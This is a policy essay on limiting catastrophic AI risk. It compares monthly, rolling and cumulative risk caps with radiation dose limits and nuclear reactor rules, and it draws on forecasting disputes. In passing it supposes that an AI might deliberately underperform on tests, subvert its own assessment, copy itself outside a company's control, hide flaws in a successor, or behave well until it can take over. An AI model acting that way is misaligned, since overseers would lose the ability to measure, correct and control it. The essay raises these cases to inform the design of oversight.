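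In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) advise governments and companies to leave wide safety margins when they set thresholds, but deliberately draw no red lines of their own.

### What companies and laws require

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 AI companies promised to define the point at which severe risks would become intolerable. They could define it by a model's capabilities, by estimates of risk or in other ways. Most of the resulting safety frameworks use capabilities.

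Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the frameworks of twelve companies, all of which got below 25% on defining a risk tolerance. Some companies did specify a severity of harm. OpenAI referred to thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. xAI set its threshold for misuse at more than a hundred deaths or $1 billion in damage. But no company combined a severity with a probability it would accept. Google DeepMind explicitly declined to set acceptance criteria for the risk that an AI pursues goals of its own, calling its thresholds in that area exploratory.

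One of OpenAI's thresholds covers a period of time, but it measures the speed of AI progress rather than risk. It applies if AI helps to produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and that pace continues for several months.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had since published fuller versions of their frameworks, but that these still "sometimes lack quantitative thresholds". The institute urged Anthropic to adopt numerical thresholds tied to risk and to restore its commitments to pause development, which the company had weakened. A numerical threshold can be a test score, so the finding does not show that any of the five companies now states an acceptable probability of catastrophe.

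Existing laws mostly make companies follow rules they have written themselves. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and allows fines of up to $1 million each time they violate it, according to Stelling and colleagues. In the European Union, developers can comply with the AI Act by signing a code of practice that requires a framework meeting certain criteria. An authority enforcing a company's framework has no numerical risk limit to apply unless the framework contains one.

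Illinois recently passed a law, SB 315, under which auditors check whether a company follows its own framework. Under GAAIA, a proposed federal law, government-licensed auditors would also judge whether the company's measures are adequate against catastrophic risk, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. This would regulate risk more directly than a limit on computing power or a delay before release. But an auditor's opinion that safeguards are adequate does not cap the probability of catastrophe, and two auditors could tolerate very different probabilities.

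### Limits on the total

None of these proposals combines a monthly or yearly limit with a cap on total risk, and a brief search found no others that do. The AI Futures Project's 40% figure is the closest to a total cap, but the group used it only to calculate the monthly average. Its proposed rule would not stop companies from exceeding it.

In the paper's conclusion, Gan points out that a budget for cumulative hazard would limit the probability of catastrophe directly. A budget of 0.51, for example, would cap it at 40% however long development took. The lab would still have to learn enough about safety before the deadline, as it does under a monthly ceiling. Such a budget is not one of the six rules that the paper models.

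## Can catastrophic AI risk be counted like a radiation dose?

Catastrophic AI risk can be counted like a radiation dose only in part. Hazards from different months add up as doses do, but people can only estimate an AI hazard, whereas a badge can record a dose. The ICRP does not apply its dose limits directly to accidents that may never happen. An old dose can still cause cancer, but most of the AI risk that people have already survived can no longer harm them. AI development also may not end, as a radiation worker's career does. A cap on total AI risk can still make sense as a promise made in advance.

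The account of potential exposure below comes from the ICRP, and the dispute over AI probabilities comes from published work. The arguments about survived risk, the missing end point, shared accounts and proxies, and the calculations that apply the radiation and emission rules to AI, are mostly inferences from those rules.

### Accidents that may never happen

An employer can read a worker's radiation dose from a badge and compare it with the limit, but no instrument records how close an AI company came to causing a catastrophe last month.

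Catastrophic AI risk is better compared to a potential exposure, which may or may not happen, such as one from an equipment failure. In 1990 the ICRP wrote that dose limits "do not apply directly" to potential exposures. It thought regulators should ideally add risk limits, which account for both the probability of a dose and the harm it would do. But regulators can only infer that probability from scenarios about the future.

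The ICRP's simplest measure is a person's annual chance of death:

risk = probability of the exposure in a year × probability of death if it happens

Suppose a worker has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an accident that would deliver 100 mSv. If the risk of fatal cancer is 4% per sievert, that dose carries a 0.4% risk, so the worker's risk of fatal cancer from such an accident is 4 in a million a year.

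The ICRP recommended no annual risk limit in 1990. It later published guideline figures of 2 in 10,000 a year for workers and 1 in 100,000 a year for the public, and its 2007 recommendations kept them. The workers' figure equals the risk of fatal cancer from 5 mSv, the average annual dose in some of the more exposed jobs. The ICRP calls these figures constraints because each applies to a single source of risk, so a person near several sources could face a higher total.

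A regulator can turn a constraint into a design rule for a nuclear plant. If an accident has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, the public constraint allows at most a 1% chance of death if the accident happens. At a 5% risk of death per sievert, that corresponds to a dose of 200 mSv.

ICRP's *Protection from Potential Exposures* (1997) covers "common smaller accidents" and treats them as conceptually simpler than accidents that affect many people. The ICRP had advised in 1990 against relying on the probability multiplied by the number of deaths for large accidents. A 1 in 100 chance of 100 deaths and a 1 in a million chance of a million deaths both give one expected death, but people may not consider them equally bad. A limit on AI takeover alone avoids this problem because it counts only one outcome. The problem returns if the limit also covers smaller disasters, such as a cyberattack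 that kills thousands.

Accidents also have many possible causes. The ICRP pointed out that a constraint on each sequence of events does not limit the total risk from all of them. It also urged caution about estimates of the total, because nobody can foresee every unlikely event that might start an accident. Similarly, according to Ziosi and colleagues, AI companies tend to judge each type of risk separately in their safety frameworks and often do not explain how to add the risks up.

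If an AI takeover would kill everyone, a company at the proposed cap of a 1% risk of takeover a month would expose each person to an 11.4% risk of death a year. That is about 11,000 times the ICRP's constraint for the public.

Radiation protection relies on inference too, since nobody can observe the cancer risk from 10 mSv. But an inspector can decide whether a worker's dose was within the limit without knowing how much harm each millisievert does. An AI risk limit would apply to the uncertain risk itself, so a dispute about the estimate would also be a dispute about whether the company broke the law.

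### Are the probabilities good enough to regulate by?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a government that restricts people's freedom must be able to justify its reasons to the public, including any probability it relies on.

Insurers can justify their estimates of accident risk with data on similar drivers, but no past event is similar enough to human extinction caused by AI to justify an estimate in the same way. Astronomers have never observed an asteroid impact that threatened humanity, but they can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts because size and frequency are physically related. Narayanan and Kapoor see no comparable theory for AI. Estimates of extinction risk from AI therefore depend on the judgement of forecasters, who disagree widely.

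Their main evidence is a 2022 forecasting tournament, described by Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute. The participants were 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. The table gives the figures that Narayanan and Kapoor report for the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100.

| Group | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
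| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

The tournament ended just before the release of ChatGPT, so these figures are a poor guide to what people think now. But months of discussion changed few participants' minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a later project that brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and the sceptical group at 0.12%, a roughly 170-fold difference.

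A forecaster's record cannot settle the matter either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who gives the same figures but never goes below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two differ on only 1% of events, and only slightly on those. With a floor of ε = 0.01 and a standard scoring method, their average scores differ by roughly ε², or 0.0001. Random variation in the average shrinks only with the square root of the number of forecasts, so it would take on the order of 1/ε⁴, or 100 million, forecasts to tell them apart. A forecaster can therefore have an excellent record on ordinary events and still vastly overestimate the probability of rare ones.

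Disagreement on this scale would make a risk limit hard to apply. Suppose the cap is 1% a month, and two assessors put a company's monthly risk at 3% and 0.02%. The ordinary average is 1.51%, which is over the cap. The geometric average, the square root of the two figures multiplied together, is 0.24%, which is well under the cap. Whether the company could continue would depend on which formula the regulator chose.

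One reply is that regulators of other rare accidents also rely on modelled probabilities. The American aviation limit is one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours, and a single aircraft would have to fly continuously for more than 100,000 years to test it. Britain's nuclear regulator cannot check its limits by waiting for accidents either. According to Ziosi and colleagues, it considers a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year unacceptable and one below 1 in a million broadly acceptable.

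Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, argue that sound engineering requires putting a number on uncertainty, even if it is a guess, and updating it as people learn more. They want AI companies to publish their estimates of total risk, the reliability of their safeguards and the remaining risk they would accept. They expect honest figures to show that the companies' work is reckless.

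Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, also defends using probabilities in policy, arguing that they complement other tools, such as scenario planning, and let people see who consistently predicts AI progress accurately. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI progress, but doubt that skill at making them carries over to predicting extinction.

The comparison with aviation and nuclear power shows that regulators can use the probability of a catastrophe without waiting for one to happen, but it does not show that AI estimates are as good as those for reactors. Engineers can break a reactor accident into steps and measure how often many of the parts fail. If a pump fails once in 1,000 attempts, and so does an independent backup, both will fail together about once in a million attempts. Ziosi and colleagues describe early attempts to model AI-assisted cyberattacks step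 by step, but note that there is no relevant historical data on loss of control. Collman and colleagues also warn that an AI system might actively subvert its own assessment, which a reactor cannot do.

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that help whether the risk is high or negligible, and to reject restrictions on AI development. Unreliable estimates alone do not justify rejecting restrictions, because a risk that nobody can estimate may be high. Their argument also depends on the view that people who want restrictions must first justify their estimates.

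Even rough estimates might be enough to distinguish a company that runs a 10% risk of catastrophe each month from one that runs a 0.01% risk, but they could not reliably distinguish 1.1% from 0.9%, as a strict legal limit of 1% would require.

### Does risk that people have survived still count?

A worker who has received 400 mSv has an added 1.6% chance of fatal cancer at the ICRP's rate, and much of that risk may remain. If a company ran a 1% risk of catastrophe last month and none occurred, usually none of that risk remains. The main reason for keeping a lifetime dose record therefore does not apply to most AI risk.

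Radiation protection itself limits workers' accident risk by the year. The ICRP's constraint is 2 in 10,000 a year, and if no accident happens this year, this year's risk does not reduce what the constraint allows next year.

So why should survived risk reduce an AI company's future allowance? The best answer is that a limit on the total is a promise about the whole period, made before anyone knows the outcome. Suppose a government promises that the chance of catastrophe will never exceed 40%. The companies use up the whole allowance, nothing goes wrong, and the government grants a new one because the old risk is over. The chance of catastrophe across both allowances is

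1 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 64%

A third allowance raises the total risk to 78%. If survival justifies resetting the count once, it justifies resetting it every time, because the question arises only if people have survived. The promised 40% cap would then not limit the total risk.

Yet there is a case for looking only at future risk. Suppose the companies have used up the allowance, and one last project with a 0.1% risk would make all existing AI systems much safer. A strict cap would forbid the project, even though doing it would reduce the risk from then on. NASA faces a similar problem, and it can waive its career limit for a particular mission if it justifies the decision. The argument about promises allows such an exception, as long as the reason is something other than having survived the earlier risks. The government would also have to admit that the total risk will exceed the figure it promised.

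Survival is weak evidence that the assessors overestimated the risk. Suppose an assessor considers it equally likely that a company's true risk is 1% a month or 0.01% a month. The chance of surviving a year is 88.6% at the higher risk and 99.9% at the lower. After a year without a catastrophe, the probability that the higher figure is correct falls only from 50% to 47%. After five years it is about 36%. A regulator therefore has little reason to erase old entries just because no catastrophe has happened.

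### When the danger outlasts the month

Some AI risk does persist. If a company publishes a model's weights (the numbers needed to run it), other people can keep copies that the company cannot recall. A model might also have copied itself to another computer or hidden a flaw in its successor. In those cases, the danger may remain even after a month without incidents.

The closest radiation concept is the committed dose, which counts decades of future exposure in the year a person takes in the radioactive material. When a company releases a model, a regulator could likewise count all the risk the model is expected to create later against the company's limit.

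The ICRP uses a similar method for plants that release long-lived radioactive material every year. To keep future annual doses within the limits, planners can calculate the dose commitment, which is the total dose that one year's releases will eventually cause. For AI, suppose a company publishes one model a year, and each adds 0.02% to the annual risk for ten years, until better defences make it harmless. The added risk grows from 0.02% in the first year to about 0.2% a year from the tenth year on, when ten dangerous models are in use. That is also the total risk from one model over its ten years, so limiting the commitment from each year's releases would also limit the later build-up.

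The method depends on knowing how long the danger lasts. Physicists know how fast plutonium decays, but an old AI model may become more dangerous if users find better ways to train it further or connect it to new tools. If models never became harmless, each release would permanently raise the annual risk.

### No retirement age

An annual dose limit also limits the lifetime dose because careers end. At 20 mSv a year, a worker receives at most 940 mSv between 18 and 65. A constant limit on the rate of AI risk does not limit the total risk unless development stops or the danger ends.

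If the risk stays at 1% a month, the chance of at least one catastrophe passes 50% after 69 months and 90% after about 19 years. The table shows this chance at each constant rate.

| Constant risk | After 10 years | After 47 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% a month | 70% | 99.7% | More than 99.99% |
| 1% a year | 9.6% | 38% | 63% |
| 1 in 10,000 a year | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| 1 in 100,000 a year | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.1% |

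The lack of an end point is therefore a serious problem for a cap of 1% a month and a minor one for a cap near the ICRP's public constraint. If the annual limit is strict enough, a separate limit on total risk would add little for centuries.

A limit that tightens over time keeps the total hazard bounded only if it tightens fast enough. Suppose the cumulative hazard allowed in the first year is 0.12, roughly what a 1% monthly cap allows. If the allowance halves every year, the total over all years is 0.24, which means a 21% chance of catastrophe. If the allowance is 0.12 divided by the number of the year, it still falls (0.12, 0.06, 0.04 and so on), but the total grows without bound. The chance of catastrophe reaches 46% after a century and keeps rising.

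The AI Futures Project's example covered 18 months, and in Gan's model the danger ends once the lab has developed the final AI model. If that is right, a monthly cap does limit the total risk, but only as long as development stays on schedule. Unlike a worker's 65th birthday, the date when AI stops being dangerous isn't known in advance. It depends on unfinished research, and each month of delay adds another month at the permitted risk.

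### Whose account?

A dose limit applies to a person's total dose from all the regulated activities the ICRP considers relevant. The ICRP also constrains each source separately, so that several together are less likely to push someone over the limit. For example, it recommends that waste disposal give a member of the public no more than about 0.3 mSv a year, within the overall limit of 1 mSv.

The proposed cap of 1% a month for each AI company corresponds to the radiation constraint on a single source. The proposal has no equivalent of the limit on one person's total dose. If a government wanted to keep everyone's total risk to 1% a month, three companies could have about 0.33% each, and a fourth would reduce each share to 0.25%. Gan's joint ceiling for three companies is a total limit of this kind.

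An account of catastrophic AI risk would be simpler than one for radiation in one respect. Neighbours of a nuclear plant receive different doses, so regulators have to identify those who receive the most. Everyone would face the same risk from a catastrophe that killed everyone, so one account could cover the whole population.

But no regulator oversees every AI company. Maintenance workers who move between nuclear plants pose a related problem, because they may come under several regulators. The ICRP asks their employers and the plant operators to cooperate and take account of earlier doses. An account of AI risk would need similar cooperation between countries, including rivals with reasons to hide their risks from each other.

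A country could count only the risk from its own companies, much as dose limits leave out natural background radiation. However, tightening a dose limit does not change background radiation, whereas in Gan's model of a continuing race, a ceiling on one country's companies raises the world's risk.

The people who bear the risk also differ. A radiation worker chooses the job and is paid for it, and the ICRP's risk constraint for workers is 20 times looser than its constraint for the public. Most people exposed to the risk of an AI catastrophe have no say in how a company runs its experiments, so the public constraint is the fairer comparison.

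### Fuel, computing power and capability

If nobody can measure the risk directly, a regulator can limit something related to it. American air permits restrict fuel or hours of operation because inspectors can check them. The Louisiana-Pacific ruling encouraged this practice. For AI, the usual candidates are the computing power a company uses and the capabilities of its models.

| | Fuel or hours | Computing power | Capability |
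|---|---|---|---|
| Can an inspector check it? | Yes, from ordinary records | More easily than risk | Partly, through tests |
| Does it add up over time? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Is there a known conversion to the harm? | Usually, at least roughly | No | No |

A fuel limit works because the regulator knows roughly how much pollution each gallon causes. The figure can be unreliable, as in many of the natural gas permits, but an inspector can test the equipment and correct the figure.

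Nobody has a comparable figure for the risk per unit of computing power. The same amount could train a dangerous model, improve its safeguards or answer customers' questions. Better algorithms also let a company train a stronger model with the same computing power, so a fixed limit becomes looser each year. A regulator could still use a computing limit to slow development, but could not convert it into a probability of catastrophe.

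Capability is more closely tied to the danger, and most companies' safety frameworks rely on it. Ziosi and colleagues object that capability thresholds often leave out circumstances that affect the risk, such as who might attack and what they want. A capability score also cannot serve as a running total. Two models that each score 60% on a hacking test do not add up to 120%, and running one model for a second year does not double its score, although it may give people twice as long to misuse it. A company can therefore use a capability threshold to decide when to add safeguards, but not to track how much of a risk allowance it has used.

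AI tests also differ from air permits, which start from the most a plant could emit. Collman and colleagues point out that an AI test gives only a lower bound on what a model can do. Users may get more out of the model later with further training or better tools, and a highly capable model may deliberately do badly on the test.

A regulator who copied the air permit rule would assume a model could do anything the evidence had not ruled out, and the company would have to prove otherwise. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has a similar but weaker requirement. Companies must include a safety margin for abilities their tests may have missed and for later improvements, but Ziosi and colleagues report that companies often omit it.

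## How could a rolling AI risk limit and a cumulative one work together?

A rolling limit would control how quickly AI companies create catastrophic risk, and a cumulative cap would control the total they create. A monthly maximum would stop them from using a whole year's allowance at once. The arithmetic is easy, but it is harder to decide what should happen when assessors revise an old estimate or when the total allowance runs out.

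### Three layers

The limits below are an illustration worked out for this section, and no source proposes them. All the AI companies under one regulator share a single account, and their combined cumulative hazard may be at most:

- 0.05% in any month
- 0.2% in any twelve consecutive months
- 1% in total, with no reset

A cumulative hazard of 1% gives a 0.995% chance of catastrophe, so at this level hazard and probability are almost the same.

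These numbers are only illustrative. The AI Futures Project's example would allow a single company to take on the whole 1% risk in one month. On the other hand, if an AI takeover killed everyone, a risk of 0.2% a year would be 200 times the ICRP's constraint for the public.

The table shows the most cumulative hazard that each combination of limits would allow.

| Limits in force | One month | Twelve months | Ten years | Fifty years |
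|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly only | 0.05% | 0.6% | 6% | 30% |
| Rolling only | 0.2% | 0.2% | 2% | 10% |
| Total only | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Monthly and rolling | 0.05% | 0.2% | 2% | 10% |
| All three | 0.05% | 0.2% | 1% | 1% |

The rolling limit alone would let companies run a 0.2% risk every year forever. If only the total applied, they could run the full 1% in a day, before anyone had learned from the first part of it. Adding the monthly maximum to the total would stretch this to at least 20 months. With the rolling limit as well, using up the total would take at least 52 months, with four months at the maximum in each of the first four years and four more at the start of the fifth.

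Adding up monthly risk figures is a safe way to track cumulative risk, because the chance of at least one failure is never greater than the sum of the separate chances, even if the failures are related. This rule is called Boole's inequality, and engineers rely on it when they divide a permitted chance of failure among the steps of a plan, as in *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026). The sum is only slightly too high when the chances are small. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (2014) puts the true chance of failure at about 0.99% for a budget of 1%.

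The inequality doesn't correct bad estimates. If every monthly figure is a third of the true one, the total will be too. There is also no agreed way to measure what the account would record. Ziosi and colleagues list this as an open problem: how to express AI risk in figures that can be compared and that reveal a build-up across the industry.

### Four cases

If companies run a steady risk of 0.2% a year, they never exceed the rolling limit, but they use up the cumulative limit after five years. For it to last longer, the yearly risk has to fall.

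Suppose the regulator counts calendar years instead of rolling ones, and companies run a risk of 0.05% a month from September through April. That adds only 0.2% to each calendar year, but it totals 0.4% in eight months. A rolling limit would have allowed them no risk from January to August. Since no company can cut its risk to zero overnight, a rolling limit would in practice force them to spread the risk more evenly.

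**Falling risk.** The yearly risk starts at 0.2% and halves every year. The sum is

0.2% + 0.1% + 0.05% + … = 0.4%

so the total never exceeds 0.4%, however long the companies operate. They don't need to improve this fast to stay within 1%. If the risk falls by a fifth each year, the sum is 0.2% ÷ 0.2 = 1%. If it falls by only a tenth each year, the companies use up the total during the seventh year. For an industry that starts at the yearly limit, the total is therefore a demand to reduce risk by at least 20% a year.

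After two years recorded at 0.2% each, the account stands at 0.4%. Assessors then discover a danger they had missed and triple their estimate for each year to 0.6%, three times the rolling limit. This raises the account to 1.2%, which is above the cumulative limit, although the companies complied with every limit at the time.

### Why plans for the future are not enough

The AI Futures Project wants assessors to estimate risk over a specific future period, but research on self-driving vehicles has found a problem with this approach.

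*Planning on a (Risk) Budget* (Huang et al., 2021) studies software that plans a vehicle's next N steps, carries out the first and then plans again. To keep the chance of a collision over a whole journey below a limit, the designer gives each plan a proportionate share of that limit. But the software can put a plan's entire share into the first step, then do the same in the next plan, which gets a fresh share. The risk over the journey can therefore reach N times the limit even though every plan stays within its share.

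An AI company could do this too. Suppose it submits a new twelve-month plan every month, each with a total hazard of 0.2%, all in the first month. If the regulator checks only the plans, the company can reach a total hazard of 2.4% in a year. A monthly maximum of 0.05% would reduce this to 0.6%, which is still three times the rolling limit of 0.2%.

Huang and colleagues solved the problem with a running risk budget. After each step, the software subtracts the risk of that step and the risk of having to brake immediately afterwards. The next plan must fit into what is left. The software also keeps enough in reserve for an emergency stop. If no acceptable plan fits the budget, the vehicle stops.

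For AI, the regulator would have to record each past month's risk in the account before approving the next plan. Estimates of future risk would still be necessary, because a record of past risk cannot stop a dangerous project before it begins.

### Layered limits at nuclear reactors

American nuclear plants already apply several limits at once to a probability that nobody can observe. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Final Revised Model Safety Evaluation* describes how these limits work for repairs.

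When one of a plant's backup safety systems fails, its licence gives the operator a fixed time to fix it, such as seven days, before the reactor must shut down. Under an optional programme, the operator can calculate a longer time from a computer model of possible accidents. Several limits then apply to the chance of damage to the reactor's core:

- The operator may not deliberately put the plant into a condition where the chance of core damage exceeds 1 in 1,000 a year.
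- The chance of core damage added during one repair may be at most 1 in 100,000.
- If the operator expects to use more than a tenth of that, it must take steps to reduce the risk, such as postponing other work.
- No repair may take longer than 30 days, whatever the model shows.
- The extra risk from the whole programme must stay below 1 in 100,000 a year.

Suppose a failed pump raises the chance of core damage by 2 in 10,000 a year. The operator has about 18 days to repair it before the added chance reaches 1 in 100,000. If the operator expects the repair to take more than about two days, it must start reducing the risk. The limit for one repair is the same size as the limit for a year's programme, so an operator can on average use the full allowance only about once a year.

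The programme has no lifetime total, so it corresponds only to the monthly and rolling layers of the AI design. It is good evidence that a regulator can enforce layered limits on an estimated probability, but weaker evidence that one could do so for AI, because reactor engineers have failure records for many of the parts in their models.

Two of its features would be worth copying. One is the early trigger at a tenth of the limit. The other is the rule that an operator may not use the programme once a safety system can no longer do its job, even if the calculated risk is small. An AI regulator could likewise require a company to stop if a model copied itself outside the company's control, without waiting for assessors to agree on a probability.

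### How to start the account

The monthly maximum would prevent the worst accumulation of risk in the first year, but companies could still use the whole yearly allowance in four months. The EPA recommended interim limits for new plants, and the regulator could add similar ones here, perhaps 0.1% for the first three months and 0.15% for the first six.

AI companies are already operating, so assessors could also estimate their risk over the previous year. Suppose it was 0.02% a month. The twelve-month total would then start at 0.24%, already over the limit. If the companies cut their risk to 0.01% a month, the total would fall by 0.01 percentage points each month and come within the limit after four months. The regulator would have to announce a transition period, or every company would be in breach on the first day.

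Past months should not count toward the 1% total, however, because the total is a promise about the future and people have already survived the risk from those months. But if companies have already published models that may remain dangerous, the regulator should count the expected future risk from those models toward the total from the start. If that risk alone is more than 1%, the government cannot honestly promise to stay within the total.

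On some estimates, no company could comply at first. In Gan's scenario, the lab's initial model has a hazard of about 0.235% a month even if the lab stops improving it, which is almost five times the illustrative monthly maximum. If the lab put all its computing power into safety research, the hazard would take between six and seven months to fall to 0.05%. By the time the hazard had faded away, it would have added almost exactly 1% to the cumulative total. A government that believed those figures would have to choose looser limits or find a way to withdraw the existing model.

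### Should unused allowance carry over?

In the three-layer design, unused allowance carries over under the cumulative limit but not under the rolling one. If companies run a risk of only 0.1% this year, they keep the other 0.1% for later, but they still may not run more than 0.2% in any twelve months.

A more generous rule would let companies add unused allowance to a later year. A company that took no risk for four years could take a 1% risk in the fifth. The radiation limits of the 1950s worked this way. The running budget of Huang and colleagues does too if the designer lets it grow at every step, because the vehicle keeps whatever it doesn't use.

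Efficiency is a good reason to allow some flexibility. *Covariance Steering with Optimal Risk Allocation* (2020) divides a permitted 3% chance of failure among the steps of a controlled movement. When every step got an equal share, the true chance of failure stayed far below 3%, because the unused shares of the easy steps could not be transferred to the hard ones. When an algorithm divided the 3% unevenly, the true chance came very close to 3%. Similarly, a company might need much more risk in one month than another, for example when it first tests a new model. A limit of a twelfth of 0.2% every month would waste most of the allowance, so the design sets the monthly maximum at three times that average.

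Carrying unused allowance from year to year is harder to justify for AI. The algorithm could plan the whole movement because it had a model of every step, but nobody knows which year of AI development will be the most dangerous. The AI Futures Project and Gan expect most of the danger to come late. With carry-over, developers could save allowance during several quiet years and use it to rush through the most dangerous stage, when people would most need time to notice problems and respond.

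A compromise would resemble the NRC's proposed extension for radiation workers. A company could incur up to 0.3% risk in twelve months if its total for twenty-four months stayed within 0.4%. This would help a company whose project slipped from one year to the next, but would not let it accumulate unused allowance for a decade.

### Decisions that nobody can reverse

If a company offers a model only through its own servers, the regulator can count the model's risk month by month, because the company can still withdraw the model. Monthly counting comes too late for a model whose weights have been published, because the company can no longer withdraw it.

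Suppose each published model adds 0.02% a year for ten years, or 0.2% altogether. Companies publish one at the start of each year for five years and do nothing else that carries risk. If the regulator charges the risk as it arises, the account after five years shows

0.02% × (5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1) = 0.3%

and appears to leave 0.7%. But those models will add another 0.7% over the following years, and nobody can prevent it by slowing down. The companies have already committed the whole 1%.

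The regulator could avoid this by counting the full 0.2% when a company decides to publish, as with a committed dose. The fifth release would then visibly use up the allowed total, and the regulator would refuse a sixth.

It is less clear how to apply the shorter limits. A strict rule would count the full 0.2% in one month, which is four times the monthly maximum, so it would forbid any release with a lifetime hazard above 0.05%. A looser rule would reserve the full amount from the total but count only 0.02% toward each year's rolling limit. Companies could then publish five such models in their first month, as long as they did nothing else. The strict rule seems better, because the shorter limits exist partly to give people time to learn from one decision before the next, and discovering a problem later is of little use if nobody can recall the models.

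The same reasoning applies to a training run that might produce something the company cannot contain. The regulator should count the run's risk against the company's risk limit before the run begins, including the risk of stopping it halfway. The AI Futures Project notes that companies might need explicit contingency plans for a run that "ends up more capable than expected". If a company has no such plan, the regulator should count more risk for the run.

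### When assessors change their minds

Large revisions to past risk estimates are likely. According to *Dark Speculation* (2025), analysts have not yet imagined many of the ways AI could cause a catastrophe, so they cannot assign probabilities to them. When they discover a new one, the estimate for past months may rise sharply.

The ICRP more than tripled its estimate of cancer risk between 1977 and 1990, but nobody's dose record changed, because the limits were in sieverts. An AI account would be in units of risk, so a new estimate would change the record.

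In the fourth case, where the tripled estimate moves the account from 0.4% to 1.2%, the regulator has three main options.

| Treatment of the first two years | Account | Allowance left | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the old figures | 0.4% | 0.6% | The total could reach 1.8% on the new estimate |
| Correct them and punish the companies | 1.2% | None | Companies pay for the assessors' mistake |
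| Correct them without punishment | 1.2% | None | Companies may have to stop without having broken a rule |

Keeping the old figures would be simplest, and companies could rely on them. But the government would then be knowingly exceeding the limit on risk that it promised people.

The third option is the most defensible. A company that gave assessors accurate information should not face a fine, but the correction should still restrict what it does next. The rules for reactors contain a partial precedent. If a plant's condition changes during a repair, the operator must recalculate the time allowed, normally within 12 hours. If the new time is shorter than the time that has already passed, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires the operator to begin the steps toward shutdown, even if the operator has done nothing wrong. The precedent is only partial because the rule responds to a change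 in the plant, not to the discovery of a mistake in the original calculation.

A safety margin would make such shocks less common. The regulator could count a cautious estimate of companies' risk against their limits, much as NASA once applied its 3% limit to nearly the worst plausible case. If it had counted three times the assessors' best estimate from the start, the tripling in the fourth case would have changed nothing. But companies could then have run only a third as much risk, as measured by the best estimate.

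Estimates can also fall. If assessors find that a supposed danger was impossible, the regulator should return the allowance charged for it, so that the account still reflects what people know. But the regulator should require specific evidence, and a period without a catastrophe is too weak. *CENTRY* offers one source of evidence for systems already in use. It compares a system's behaviour with what a statistical model predicted, looks for the cause of any difference, and updates its risk estimates. This could reveal that a system is less reliable than assessors thought. It would reveal less about a model that behaves well until it has a chance to take over.

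### When the total runs out

At 1%, the government could order companies to stop, allow them to continue with the public's consent, or reset the count.

Huang and colleagues count a stationary vehicle as safe, so the vehicles they studied can stop adding risk by halting. AI companies have no equivalent, because their existing models may still be dangerous after they stop developing new ones, and the account keeps rising. The regulator must therefore order a stop before the account reaches the cap. If companies need six months to shut down their most dangerous systems safely, at a hazard of 0.02% a month, the shutdown will add 0.12%, so the regulator should act when the account reaches 0.88% to stay within a 1% cap. It should act even earlier to allow for later corrections to the estimates.

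Consent would mean that a legislature votes for a specific increase in the total. It might raise the total from 1% to 1.2% after a public account of the benefits the extra risk would bring. This has some support within the industry. OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework* argues that democratic processes, rather than any single lab, should decide the pace of AI.

A public vote is a weaker form of consent than a worker's agreement to more radiation. A German worker who has reached the career limit can refuse the extra 10 mSv a year, but a person who loses the vote on AI faces the same risk as everyone else. People in other countries have no vote. Requiring a large majority, or agreement between several countries, would partly address this. The government should also publish the total risk since the start, so that voters can see how much earlier votes have already added.

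Resetting the cumulative count would defeat its purpose. If companies run a 0.2% risk each year and the count returns to zero every five years, the cumulative limit never restricts them, and only the shorter limits do.

The government could also plan for exhaustion from the beginning. Huang and colleagues define a limit with a fixed part and a part that grows with time. For AI, the cap might be

total allowed after T years = 0.8% + 0.02% × T

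Companies that had used up the fixed part could continue at 0.02% a year, a tenth of the ordinary rate. The German career limit has a similar form. The cap would reach 1% after ten years and 2.8% after a century, so the government could not call it a permanent 1% limit. But a growing cap would be a more realistic promise if some risk from AI never goes away.

### Could a used-up total make people less safe?

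Once the cumulative limit is reached, enforcing it strictly would forbid even a project that made existing AI systems safer. If those systems add 0.04% to the total risk each year, an experiment that adds 0.02% once and then halves the yearly risk would offset its own risk within a year.

The regulator could reserve part of the total for such projects and approve one only if it expects the project to prevent more risk than it adds. Companies would then have a reason to describe ordinary research as safety research. The AI Futures Project faced this problem in its proposal for minimum safety spending, and suggested requiring companies to publish their safety code and results. A company that passed off capability research as safety research would then pay for it and share the benefit with its competitors. The regulator could set the same condition for projects that use the reserve, with exceptions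 for results that would be dangerous to publish.

A harder objection to answer is that if one country's companies stop, a less careful country may develop the most dangerous systems first. In Gan's model of two countries, a pause can fit within the twelve months the follower needs to catch up, but a permanent stop cannot. A cumulative cap is worse than a monthly one in this respect because it sets no date for companies to resume.

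A cap that allowed extra risk whenever a rival came close would restrict very little, because a government could almost always claim that a rival was close. Sharing the cap with the rival is a more convincing answer. In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe is 80% if both countries race and 7% if both pause for 24 months while continuing safety research. The 7% figure assumes that the danger ends when the first country finishes development. If each country's AI instead remains dangerous until that country finishes, the chance after the same pause is 79%.

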